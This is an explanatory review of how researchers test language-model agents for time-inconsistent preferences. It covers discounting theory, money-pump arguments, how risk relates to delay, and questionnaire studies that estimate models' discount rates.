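# Testing large language model agents for time-inconsistent preferences across sequential choices

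## Time-inconsistent preferences and how they are measured in a language model

A decision maker has time-inconsistent preferences when it makes a plan, learns nothing new, and then prefers something else when the time comes to act. A common example is a smoker who decides on Friday to quit on Monday, then on Monday decides to quit next week. Economists have studied this pattern since the 1950s, mostly in connection with saving and self-control. It is now also a concern for large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce answers by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. Companies run these models as agents, which complete long tasks by making many choices in sequence. An agent that abandons its plans halfway is unreliable. Someone might also exploit it with a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the agent poorer.

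Researchers have mostly tested language models for time-inconsistent preferences by asking them the questions that economists ask students, such as whether to take $100 today or $110 next week. The answers are easy to collect, but researchers can easily misinterpret them.

### Discounting and the plan that reverses

Discounting a future reward means valuing it less because it comes later. Under exponential discounting, the simplest rule, each period of delay multiplies the value by the same factor, δ (delta). In *Present bias examples*, Collins works through a case where δ is 0.95 per week. The agent values $110 next week at $104.50, so it turns down $100 today. It also prefers $110 in two weeks (about $99.30) to $100 next week ($95). In general, choosing between $100 in week t and $110 a week later means comparing 100 × δ^t with 110 × δ^(t+1). Dividing both by δ^t leaves 100 and 110 × δ,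 so the choice doesn't depend on t. As weeks pass, only t changes, so the agent never has a reason to revise its plan.

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1956) asked whether a person who chooses the best available spending plan, and is free to reconsider it later, will still follow it if everything turns out as expected. He showed that if the weight on a future date depends on how far away the date is, the person will in general follow the plan only when the discount rate is constant. For example, someone who decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958 will confirm the decision in 1957 only if the relative importance of the two years has not changed. Strotz also described how a person who foresees this problem might respond, either by restricting their future choices in advance or by picking the best plan among those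 they will actually carry out.

The model that most later work uses comes from Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*. It adds one parameter, β (beta):

U = u(0) + β × (δ × u(1) + δ² × u(2) + δ³ × u(3) + …)

Here u(k) is the satisfaction that arrives k periods from now, and β, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight on everything that is not immediate once, by the same proportion. The weights run 1, βδ, βδ² and so on, which is exponential discounting when β is 1. Laibson took the form from the economists Phelps and Pollak, who had used it in 1968 to describe how one generation regards the next. He called it "quasi-hyperbolic" because it approximates the hyperbolic curves, steep at first and then flat, that psychologists had fitted to the behavior of animals and people.

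Suppose β = 0.7 and δ = 1 per week, so the agent has no ordinary impatience. It values $100 now at 100 and $110 next week at 0.7 × 110 = 77, so it takes the $100. If the choice is between $100 in ten weeks and $110 in eleven, β applies to both rewards. They are worth 70 and 77 to the agent, which plans to wait for the $110. Ten weeks later, the $100 is immediate and worth 100, while the $110 is still worth 77, so the agent takes the $100 even though the offer hasn't changed and it has learned nothing new.

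The reward amounts determine whether a test detects such an agent. With these two rewards and δ at 1, the agent reverses its plan only if β is below 100/110, or about 0.91. An agent with β = 0.95 values next week's $110 at $104.50, so it waits every time and appears consistent.

### Impatience and present bias

An agent can be very impatient without ever reversing a plan. For example, an agent with δ = 0.5 per week and β = 1 values next week's $110 at $55 today, so it takes $100 today instead. It also plans to take $100 in week ten over $110 in week eleven, and it makes the same choice when week ten arrives.

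Present bias is the extra weight an agent gives to immediate outcomes, which β captures. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, express this with a short-run discount rate of 1 − βδ and a long-run rate of 1 − δ. The agent that reverses in week ten discounts by 30% over the first week and not at all after that, while the impatient agent discounts by 50% every week. Both take the $100 when choosing between now and next week, so that question alone can't distinguish them. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, accordingly say that estimating β and δ requires both choices between the present and the future and choices between two future dates.

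In people, noticeable discounting over a day or a week is already evidence of present bias. If someone cares 1% more about today than about tomorrow, and discounts at a constant rate, then a year from now counts for only 0.99^365, or about 0.026, of today, and people generally care about next year much more than that. This argument relies on what is already known about how people value next year. With a language model, the researcher has to measure the long-run answers too.

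Many psychologists use a different curve, in which a reward after a delay t has the weight 1/(1 + kt), and summarize a person by a single number, k. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people partly by k. A higher k means steeper discounting. The formula assumes that the discount rate falls with delay, so any k above zero implies reversals for some pair of rewards, even if the agent never showed one. A test of consistency would have to establish the shape of the discount curve, which fitting k takes for granted.

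β can also be estimated without observing a preference reversal. Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, asked models two questions from an international survey: what sum in one year, and what sum in ten years, would be as good as $100 today? The two answers determine both β and δ. Suppose a model answers $150 and $300. Then δ is (150/300)^(1/9), about 0.93, and β is 100/(0.93 × 150), about 0.72. This β describes the shape of a curve through two points. It looks like strong present bias, but the model has never chosen between two future dates, and nobody has asked it again later to see whether it changed its mind.

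### What one sitting can test

How far such answers reach is a question that Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, settled with some care. The economist Yoram Halevy distinguished three properties and ran a classroom experiment that measured all of them. Students chose between a payment and a slightly different one a week later. In week zero they answered for "now or next week" and for "week four or week five". In week four they chose again between payment that day and payment in week five. Each property says that two of the three answers agree:

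| Property | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | In week zero, about now or next week | In week zero, about week four or week five |
| Time invariance | In week zero, about now or next week | In week four, about now or next week |
| Time consistency | In week zero, about week four or week five | In week four, about those same two dates |

Any two of the properties imply the third. Each property requires two of the three answers to match, so if two properties hold, all three answers match. The agent with β = 0.7 satisfies time invariance because it always takes immediate money. It breaks stationarity, so it must also break time consistency.

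A questionnaire completed in one sitting supplies only the two week-zero answers. It tests stationarity, and any conclusion about changed plans has to assume time invariance. That assumption was a poor one for Halevy's students. Of the 117 in the main experiment, 61 were time-inconsistent in the lists with $100 payments, and 25 of them had given stationary answers in week zero. Another 15 students gave non-stationary answers in week zero but kept to their plans. Judging everyone by the first sitting would therefore have misclassified 40 of the 117. Only three students showed the textbook combination of present bias in week zero and unchanged attitudes in week four. These counts treat any difference in a student's switching point as real. Allowing a difference of $1 either way raises the share of time-consistent students from 48% to almost 60%.

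An agent can reasonably violate stationarity while keeping to its plans. In Strotz's example, a drinker values champagne on September 26 more than on other days because it is the drinker's birthday, and values it just as much when planning in June as in August. Risk can have the same effect. Someone who doubts that a promise will be kept may take $100 today, be willing to wait when choosing between two later dates, and never revise either decision. Ericson and Laibson point out that uncertainty about such a risk can produce a hyperbolic-looking curve in an agent with fully consistent preferences. The terminology in the literature can blur the distinction between stationarity and keeping to a plan. Millner and Heal (2018) note that several well-known studies use "time consistency" to mean the combination of stationarity and time invariance, which is a stronger requirement than keeping to one's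 plans.

Halevy had no reason to consider language models, whose weights, the numbers that determine their output, stay fixed after training unless the company changes them. If a researcher sends only the words "$100 now or $110 in a week?" today and again in four weeks, the model gets identical input and has the same probability of giving each answer. Time invariance then holds by construction, so a failure of stationarity implies a failure of time consistency.

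This inference is fine for a question asked on its own, but much less safe for an agent at work. By week four, the agent's input may include the plan it wrote in week zero, a log of what it has done since, and the current date. The company may also have switched to a newer model. The agent is then responding to a different prompt, so its answers to the first questionnaire don't establish what it will do.

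### Putting the question to a model

Small decisions about the wording of a prompt matter. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used a neutral instruction to choose exactly one option, weighing the payoff of waiting against the time. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) instead worded the prompt as a request from a user who has an offer of money now or later and wants to know which to take. Advice to a user, who may have rent to pay, may not reflect the model's own preference. The order of the options can also matter more than their content. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, investment choices with a deadline that only one option could meet. The model picked the option that missed the deadline about half the time, which looked like uncertainty but happened because it tended to answer by position.

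O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that choices between dated payments reveal little about time preference even in people, because anyone able to borrow and save should take whichever payment is worth more at the going interest rate and spend it when they like. Some experimenters have therefore switched to unpleasant work, which a person has to do at a particular time. Neither reward transfers easily to a model, which has no expenses and no tedious work to dread. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a model said that it had no use for money, identified the questions as the standard test of a discount rate, and said it had answered as people tend to, citing Laibson. This explanation is weak evidence of how the model reached its answers, but it does show that the model could identify the test and the expected human result.

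Most studies use stateless calls, in which the model receives each question or batch of questions with no memory of earlier ones. Erdem and Ashok ran 100 separate sessions per model, each with 14 questions in sequence, so nothing carried over between sessions. Stateless calls prevent answers in one call from influencing answers in the next. But they also leave the model with no earlier plan to keep or abandon, and a delay such as "ten weeks from now" is described in the prompt without any time passing.

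In a continuing conversation, a model can see its earlier answers, which affects its later ones. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) had models answer a question, receive advice and answer again. They changed their answer 17.2% of the time when they could see the first one, and 33.2% when they could not. Halevy had the same concern about students and did not show them their week-zero lists in week four, remarking that a remembered answer might act as a private commitment. Hiding an agent's earlier plan measures its tendency to reverse the plan, but agents normally see their plans, so a test that shows the plan comes closer to what the agent would do.

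Using a reasoning mode or a full agent changes what is being tested. In reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate thinking before it answers, so it can calculate present values or notice that two questions are the same. *Sparks of Rationality* tested models with and without this mode, whereas Rios-Sialer and colleagues used only a model without it, partly because the extra text would have interfered with their measurements of the model's internal workings. A full agent is software that calls a model repeatedly, stores notes between calls and lets the model use tools such as a web browser or a payment account. Only in this setting does the same decision maker plan, act and face the consequences. Rios-Sialer and colleagues left multi-turn conversations and agents to future work.

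### How much disagreement chance produces

A model can give different answers to the same question even when its preferences haven't changed. It computes a probability for each possible next word, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words, and at temperature 0 it should always pick the most likely one. Even then, answers from models hosted on company servers vary. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines traced this mainly to server load, which affects how many requests a server processes together. That number changes the order in which the server adds numbers, so rounding errors differ slightly.

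How much results vary between repeated runs depends on the setup. *MemCode* (2026) ran a memory system six times at temperature 0 on 1,540 questions, and total accuracy varied by no more than 0.84 percentage points. Total accuracy understates how many answers changed, because a question that changes from right to wrong can cancel one that changes from wrong to right. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked a model for each of 6,075 forecasts three times and found that about 96% of the variation was between different items rather than between repeats. Agents may vary more from run to run. *MEME* (2026) compared four memory systems over five runs, and the one that made several model calls in a loop for each question varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in accuracy on one type of task.

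When a language model chooses between two rewards, its answers can conflict even if its preference does not depend on the date. If the model picks one option with probability p, two independent calls disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Suppose a researcher asks a model once about this week and once about week ten, and its chance of waiting is 70% both times. The answers will conflict in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, of such pairs. Even a model that picks the same option 95% of the time will contradict itself in 9.5% of them.

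The direction of the conflicts helps separate chance from present bias. Chance conflicts split evenly, 21% toward taking the money early and 21% toward waiting, while present bias would push them one way. Of Halevy's 61 inconsistent students, 37 moved toward the earlier payment, too few to rule out an even split. Repeating each question also helps. With 100 independent calls per question and a true rate near 70%, a gap of up to about 13 percentage points between the two questions is within the range expected by chance.

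Setting the temperature to 0 does not solve this problem. The model then gives its more probable answer nearly every time, whether the probability of that answer is 70% or 51%. If changing "now" to "in ten weeks" lowers an answer's probability from 51% to 49%, the recorded answer flips, and a difference of two percentage points looks like a full reversal of preference.

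## The theory of how a preference reversal becomes a sure loss

A preference reversal costs an agent money when a trader charges it for one choice and later for the opposite choice, but not when it only shows up as inconsistent answers to a questionnaire. Philosophers and economists have constructed such trading schemes since the 1950s, mostly to argue that certain preferences are irrational. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) sets a strict standard for these schemes, requiring that the agent end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which offers were coming.

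### A cycle of preferences

Gustafsson retells the first published example, from 1955. A dean has three contracts for a new professor: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only $500. But the professor prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in salary is a lot of money. These preferences break transitivity, the rule that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

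The professor starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, then $20 to swap C for B, then $20 to swap B for A. The professor then holds A again but has $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

Each trade is acceptable as long as the fee is smaller than the amount by which the professor prefers the new contract. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another should be willing to pay at least a little for it. Without this assumption, an agent could avoid every money pump by never paying for anything.

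### A plan that reverses as the date approaches

Suppose the agent with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 is due to receive $100 in week ten. In week zero, a trader offers to replace this with $110 in week eleven for an immediate fee of $1. The agent does not discount the fee, so it values the swap at $77 − $70 − $1 = $6 and accepts.

In week ten, the trader offers the $100 back for another $1. The agent compares $99 ($100 minus the fee) with $77 and accepts again. It receives $100 in week ten, as it would have without trading, but has paid $2 in fees.

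The trader could charge much more, because the agent would pay up to $7 for the first swap and up to $23 for the second, or $30 in total. In general, the first fee can reach 110β − 100β and the second 100 − 110β, which add up to 100 × (1 − β). The larger reward cancels out of this total, but it still affects whether the agent reverses. The agent with β = 0.95 always waits for the $110, but it would give up $102 next week for $100 now, because it values the $102 at $96.90. A trader who offered $102 instead of $110 could charge this agent up to $1.90 for the first swap and $3.10 for the second. An agent that looks consistent with one pair of rewards can therefore still lose money with another.

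Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, works through a version without cash fees. An agent with β = 0.5 is due 3, 2 and 1 units of consumption on three successive days, and its satisfaction each day is the logarithm of what it consumes. On day one, a trader offers 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 instead. The agent thinks this is just as good, because it wrongly believes that on day two it will care equally about the last two days. On day two, it cares twice as much about that day as the next, so it accepts 1.84 and 0.92 for the 1.46 and 1.46. It ends up with 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92, less on every day than it was originally due.

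### The independence axiom and Allais's choices

Risk can produce reversals too. The independence axiom is the rule that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, must not change which one an agent prefers. For example, an agent that prefers X to Y should also prefer a 25% chance of X to a 25% chance of Y when the other 75% leads to the same result in both cases. Together with transitivity and two more technical assumptions, the axiom implies expected utility theory, in which an agent gives each outcome a number, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and picks the gamble with the highest total.

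In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described four gambles that cause trouble for the axiom. Gustafsson gives them in dollars:

| | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. But gambles 1 and 2 have the same last column, as do gambles 3 and 4. In the first two columns, gamble 1 matches gamble 3 and gamble 2 matches gamble 4. An agent that follows the axiom and prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 must therefore prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4.

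A simpler example uses only two prizes. An agent prefers $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first pair mixed with a 75% chance of nothing, which multiplies each chance of winning by 0.25. No assignment of utilities fits both choices. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first choice means u($3,000) > 0.8 × u($4,000). Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives 0.25 × u($3,000) > 0.2 × u($4,000), which contradicts the second choice.

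Suppose an agent counts a certain payment in full but multiplies the average value of anything uncertain by 0.7. It values the 80% chance of $4,000 at 0.7 × $3,200 = $2,240, so it takes the certain $3,000. It values the 25% chance of $3,000 at 0.7 × $750 = $525 and the 20% chance of $4,000 at 0.7 × $800 = $560, so it chooses the chance of $4,000.

To exploit this agent, a trader splits the gamble into two stages. Stage one has a 75% chance of ending the gamble with nothing. Otherwise, the agent receives $3,000 in stage two. Before stage one, the trader offers, for $1, to replace the $3,000 with an 80% chance of $4,000. The agent pays because it values the gamble at $560 with the replacement and $525 without it. If the gamble continues past stage one, the trader offers the certain $3,000 back for another $1. The agent pays again because $2,999 after the fee is more than the $2,240 at which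 it values the 80% chance of $4,000.

Without trading, the agent would have received either nothing or $3,000. After trading, it either loses $1 or gains $2,998. It is worse off in both cases, by an average of 0.75 × $1 + 0.25 × $2 = $1.25.

### Looking ahead

All three schemes as described rely on a naive chooser, which ignores how its preferences will change. A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and works backward from the last one. If its β is 0.7, it foresees that it would pay to swap back in week ten, so it refuses the first swap. A sophisticated professor would see that accepting contract B leads to buying back A, for a total of $60, and would stop after paying $20 for C.

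Gustafsson replies by changing the order of the offers. The dean first asks for a fee to go away. If the professor refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B at no charge, and if the professor refuses that too, to swap A for C. The professor reasons backward from the last offer. The professor would accept C at that point, so the second offer amounts to a choice between B and C, and the professor would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between A with the fee and B without it. The professor prefers A even with the fee, so pays, although refusing all three offers would have kept A for free.

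A similar scheme works for gambles. The agent starts with the 20% chance of $4,000. The trader announces that he will offer $3,000 for the gamble if it survives stage one, but that he will go away now for $1. A sophisticated agent knows it would accept the $3,000, so refusing to pay leaves it with effectively a 25% chance of $3,000, which it values at $525. Paying lets it keep the original gamble, which it values at $560, for a net $559. It therefore pays, and ends up $1 poorer in every case than if it had refused both offers.

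A sophisticated agent with present bias also loses money, by the same arithmetic. Suppose it is due $110 in week eleven and knows that a trader will offer $100 for that payment in week ten. In week zero, it expects to accept the offer, but it values that outcome at $70 and the original payment at $77. It will therefore pay $1 to keep the trader away. This is a reasonable price for a commitment, but the agent needs the commitment only because its preferences will change.

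Laibson's sophisticated agent avoids a sure loss. On day two it will want twice as much that day as on day three, which is the split it already has, so no trader can profit by offering another. A new trader also arrives each day in his model, so nobody can sell the agent a promise not to trade with it later.

Gustafsson grants a possible objection, that paying the dean to leave is sensible because the professor can't control what a later self will choose. He criticizes the professor's preferences themselves, because they make the free option unavailable. A more technical objection is that working backward requires an agent to trust its future rationality even after it has made an irrational choice. Gustafsson's revised schemes avoid this problem because the agent pays at the first step and no further offers follow.

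### Keeping to a plan

An agent can also avoid the sure loss by making a plan and carrying it out, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice. A resolute agent with β = 0.7 pays $1 in week zero for the $110, refuses to swap back in week ten and collects the $110 a week later. It gains $9 at the trader's expense.

Rabinowicz (2014) argues in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* that every such scheme depends on an agent that decides about each offer separately. An agent that chooses a whole sequence of responses at once can't be exploited if it reasons correctly and prefers being better off. In his view, money pumps therefore support the conditional advice that people who will make decisions one at a time should have consistent preferences. He thinks this advice applies widely, because planning everything at once is inconvenient and self-control may not extend far into the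 future. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to coherence theorems partly because an agent can avoid losses without satisfying every axiom of expected utility theory.

Why would a resolute agent stick to its plan when it would rather not? McClennen's answer, as Rabinowicz reads him, is that a good plan is a compromise between the agent's earlier and later selves from which all of them gain. Gustafsson considers several other answers and rejects them all:

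- The agent may follow the plan while preferring, all things considered, to abandon it. Gustafsson calls this irrational, because the plan no longer serves the agent's ends.
- Adopting the plan may change the agent's preferences. In that case the agent escapes only by giving up the preferences that the argument criticizes.
- The plan may make it impossible to deviate. That gives the agent an extra option at the start, like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast, and the original problem did not include it.
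- The agent may value keeping to its plans for its own sake. Gustafsson doubts that a past decision is worth caring about once the reasons for it have gone.

These replies concern whether a resolute agent is rational, and they don't show that it would lose money. Gustafsson separates the two questions. He mentions an experimental finding that people do not let themselves be pumped continuously, but he doesn't count it against his view, since people who change their preferences to avoid a pump have learned the lesson of the pump. A company that runs a language model as an agent is more concerned with whether the agent loses money. If the agent reliably follows a written plan, the trader in week ten gets nothing, even if the agent's reasons for following the plan are weak.

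### Risks the agent has already faced

The scheme for gambles also assumes that after stage one, the 75% chance of getting nothing no longer matters. The economist Peter Hammond showed that an agent must obey expected utility theory if it carries out its plans and its choice at each point depends only on what can still happen. An agent with Allais's preferences therefore has to give up one of these conditions. A sophisticated chooser gives up the first, since it can't count on carrying out the plan it likes best.

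Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gave up the second. He argues that an agent has borne a risk even if the bad outcome never happened, and that this risk can still affect what it wants. After surviving stage one, such an agent still judges its options as parts of the original gamble. It therefore still compares $525 with $560, keeps its chance of $4,000 and never pays the second fee.

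Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat for two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind who gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. The coin favors Abigail, and it seems reasonable for the mother to give her the treat without tossing again. But if only the remaining options mattered, the mother would have the same reason as before to toss a coin, and she would never hand over the treat.

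Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail winning the treat by a coin toss is a different outcome from Abigail simply being given it. The past matters here because it changes what the mother is choosing between. The same reply applies to money. If an agent would regret ending up with nothing after turning down a certain $3,000, then "nothing" is a worse outcome in the first pair of gambles than in the second, and the two choices may not violate the independence axiom. If the agent would feel no such regret, Machina needs some other reason for a past risk to count, and Gustafsson doesn't think there is one.

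### What a trader needs in practice

Gustafsson's argument requires the agent to know about all the offers, because losing to someone who knows more is no sign of irrationality. A real trader doesn't have to meet that requirement and can keep the second offer secret. Even a sophisticated agent with β = 0.7 would then behave like a naive one, paying for the $110 in week zero, expecting to have no chance to swap back, and paying again when the trader returned in week ten.

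Two of the ways to escape the sure loss depend on memory. A resolute agent has to know what its plan was, and Machina's agent has to know which risks it has faced. A stateless call that offers $3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of $4,000 contains neither piece of information, so the model gives the trader the same answer whether or not it has just paid to give up the $3,000. A record of past trades helps only if the agent takes it into account.

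Fees must be less than each trade is worth to the agent but large enough to cover the trader's costs. In the gamble, the agent would pay up to about $35 for the first change and $760 for the second. How often the trader can collect depends on the scheme. The dean can repeat the cycle until the professor runs out of money or changes their mind. The present-bias scheme ends when the $100 is paid, so the trader needs another delayed payment to continue.

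The trader also has to predict the agent's choices. If the agent pays $1 to swap $100 for $110 and then refuses to swap back, the trader has given up $110 for $101. Ignoring interest, the trader profits from $1 fees only if the agent swaps back more than 9/11 of the time, or about 82%. With $5 fees, the trader breaks even if the agent swaps back one time in three. The gamble requires the agent to swap back more often, because the trader loses about $200 on average when it doesn't. With $1 fees, the agent has to swap back about 97.5% of the time. An agent whose answers vary by chance may therefore be inconsistent but not profitable to exploit this way.

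Competition removes the trader's profit. Laibson and Yariv (2007) show in *Safety in Markets* that competitive markets protect consumers from many forms of exploitation, even when their preferences are unusual. In Laibson's three-day example, competing traders offer better terms, so the agent goes from 3, 2 and 1 units to 3, 1.5 and 1.5, then back to 3, 2 and 1, wasting some effort but losing nothing. Trading costs weaken this protection, but Yariv and Laibson (2004) found in an earlier version of the paper that sure losses are then plausible only for agents with mistaken beliefs about their own future behavior.

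An agent can also do badly without anyone profiting. Laibson describes an agent that starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for days one, two and three, and trades in a competitive market until it has 3, 2 and 1. The total is still six units, but the agent is worse off by the standards it holds on each day. A test that measures only money flowing to a trader would miss this.

### How the pull of certainty resembles the pull of immediacy

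The agent in the gamble multiplied anything uncertain by 0.7, and the present-biased agent did the same to anything delayed. These can be the same agent if delayed payments sometimes fail to arrive. Suppose a promised payment has a fixed probability s of surviving each week. A payment due in t weeks then arrives with probability s^t, and an agent that marks down all uncertain payments gives it a weight of 0.7 × s^t. A payment today can't fail, so its weight is 1. These are the weights in Laibson's formula with β = 0.7 and δ = s.

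*Temptation* (Reddinger, 2025) illustrates the conversion with a promise that has an 80% chance of surviving each day. With the prizes above, $4,000 tomorrow becomes an 80% chance of $4,000, while $3,000 now is certain. If both prizes are delayed by about six days, the chance of receiving the $3,000 falls to roughly 25%, and the chance of receiving the $4,000, due a day later, falls to roughly 20%. Waiting six days and finding the promise intact is equivalent to surviving stage one, so the trader can use essentially the same scheme in both cases.

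Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito (2020), in *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time*, prove a general version. They assume that only the present is certain and that the risk of losing a future reward is constant over time. Under these assumptions, an agent has a special preference for certainty if and only if its plans reverse when the earlier reward becomes immediate. An agent that obeys the independence axiom never reverses its plans. Saito (2015), in *A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences*, shows that agents discount hyperbolically if their choices shift toward the riskier option whenever both probabilities shrink by the same factor, even when neither option was certain.

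The proof works because delay and risk combine in the same way. Let g(p) be the weight an agent gives to a probability p, with g(1) = 1. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a small prize for sure and a larger one with probability p, so that u(small) = g(p) × u(large). Multiplying both chances by q makes the smaller prize worth g(q) × g(p) × u(large) and the larger one worth g(pq) × u(large). The agent switches to the larger prize if g(pq) is greater than g(p) × g(q). Under the 0.7 rule, g(pq) is 0.7 × pq and g(p) × g(q) is 0.49 × pq, so the agent always switches. If q is instead the chance that a promise survives a delay, the same inequality means that the agent prefers to wait for the larger reward when both rewards are far away.

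The link depends on its assumptions. If the risk of losing a reward changes from week to week, an agent can violate stationarity without changing its plans, or change its plans without violating stationarity. When rewards arrive only at whole-numbered dates, present bias over a single period does not imply a preference for certainty. Chakraborty and colleagues must require present bias for delays of every length, which corrects earlier results by Halevy and Saito. The theorem also covers all prizes and probabilities at once, whereas people's choices are less orderly. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, studied Allais-type choices over a wide range of gambles and found regularities that no leading theory explains.

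Experiments suggest that the two effects are connected in people. Reddinger describes a 1995 study by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma in which 82% of participants preferred $50 now to $55 in four weeks, but only 37% preferred $50 in 26 weeks to $55 in 30. When each payment had only a 50% chance of arriving, the figures were 39% and 33%, so adding risk removed most of the attraction of immediate money. The payments were hypothetical, so Reddinger ran an experiment with real work. People divided several hundred counting tasks between two consecutive Wednesdays, choosing once two days before the first Wednesday and again on the day.

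Researchers running such experiments usually carry out only one decision, chosen at random. Reddinger estimated β at 0.895 when this gave each decision a 10% chance of counting, and at 0.281 when the choice made on the day was certain to count. Random selection, which experimenters adopted to keep people's decisions separate, may therefore have hidden much of the present bias they were trying to measure.

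## Questionnaire experiments with delayed rewards

Since 2023, researchers have asked dozens of language models to choose between money soon and more money later. In these studies, the models from 2023 look far more impatient than people, and most newer ones look more patient. But nearly all the studies measured a discount rate, and a model can have any discount rate without ever going back on a plan.

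### The impatient models of 2023

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to act as a survey participant paid in "tokens", a made-up currency. Each question offered 1,000 tokens in one month or a larger sum one to 36 months later. The larger sum included interest at one of seven rates, from 5% to 200% a year. Combining nine delays, seven rates and 22 languages produced 1,386 questions. GPT-3.5 answered each one 100 times and GPT-4 ten times, always in a fresh session.

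GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time, regardless of the interest rate. When both rewards had the same date, its choices did depend on the amounts. Goli and Singh concluded that it compared the dates first and the amounts only afterward. No discount rate can describe this rule, because an agent that discounts future rewards will wait if the later one is large enough.

GPT-4 waited even less often, 16% of the time, but a higher interest rate did make it more willing to wait. Goli and Singh estimated its discount rate at roughly 200% a year, so it valued a token due in a year at about a third as much as a token today. For dollar rewards offered in English, the estimate was 119%, while comparable studies of people had found 4% to 30%. When GPT-4 had to think step by step before answering, it waited 34.5% of the time, and its estimated discount rate fell to between 120% and 147%.

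This design could not have detected present bias, because β cancels out when both rewards are in the future. Goli and Singh placed the sooner reward a month away to keep present bias out of their estimates. Impatience may not fully explain the high rates. GPT-4 mentioned risk and uncertainty more often in its written reasons as the extra wait grew, and an agent that doubts that it will receive the later payment has a good reason to take the earlier one.

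In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) asked models to choose between an immediate reward of up to $1,000 and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. For each delay, they looked for the immediate amount at which a model chose each option half the time. The experiment had 217 settings, with 100 answers for each.

Ross and colleagues only analyzed models that passed a competence test, which required a model to prefer some money to none and to value a payment less the longer it was delayed. Six of the nine models failed. The three that passed, including GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, discounted more steeply than people. Ross and colleagues fitted the hyperbolic formula, which implies preference reversals. They never offered the models a choice between two future dates, which could have revealed a reversal.

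### Newer models and compound interest

Erdem and Ashok estimated β and δ for seven models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek R1, and compared the estimates with survey answers from 53 countries. The models showed less present bias than respondents in almost every country. Asked what sum in one year would be as good as $100 today, the models gave median answers between $100 and $110. When the delay was ten years, their medians ranged from $150 to $310.

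The middle value for ten years was $259, which is $100 compounded at 10% a year. A model that answers $110 and $259 gets a β of exactly 1, the value for an agent with no present bias. It would also give these answers if it treated the questions as a finance exercise, despite the prompt's statement that no calculation was needed. A β near 1 may therefore reflect only the model's ability to calculate compound interest.

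Other answers in the study fit no discount curve. At least two of the seven models typically chose $3,400 this month over $3,800 next month, although waiting would have added almost 12%. Yet no model's median answer required more than 10% extra for a one-year wait. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, had a β of 1.13, which would imply extra weight on the future. A model gets this value if its answers require nothing extra for a one-year wait but about $300 for a ten-year wait. Erdem and Ashok also report a δ above 1 for four models. This is hard to reconcile with the reported medians, because their formula gives such a δ only if the ten-year sum is smaller than the one-year sum.

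The most detailed measurements come from *EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests whose later version covers 16 models. Each model had to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years, and explain its choice. Each model saw 240 different offers, 20 times each. The researchers then estimated the single annual interest rate that best matched all of a model's choices. The rates ran from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, roughly what savings and investments pay.

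*EconEvals* also scored how closely each model's choices followed its best-fitting interest rate. GPT-5 scored 0.98 out of 1, and newer models generally scored higher than older ones. This is evidence against strong present bias in those models, because no single interest rate comes close to matching the choices of a strongly present-biased agent. For example, an agent with β = 0.7 and no other discounting would want $143 to give up $100 now, however short the wait. It would refuse every offer for one month, six months and one year, since the highest of them was $120, but accept many of the five-year offers.

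A weak present bias is still possible. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an overall rate of 11.3% and was especially impatient when the delay was one month. *EconEvals* suggests that it may have been allowing for the trouble of dealing with a later payment. If that trouble costs $1, the agent wants $101 after any delay instead of $100 now, which works out to about 12% a year over one month but only 0.2% a year over five years. An agent with β = 0.99 also wants about $101. A researcher could tell the two apart by repeating the questions with $10,000, since the agent with β = 0.99 would want about $101 extra and the other would still want $1 extra.

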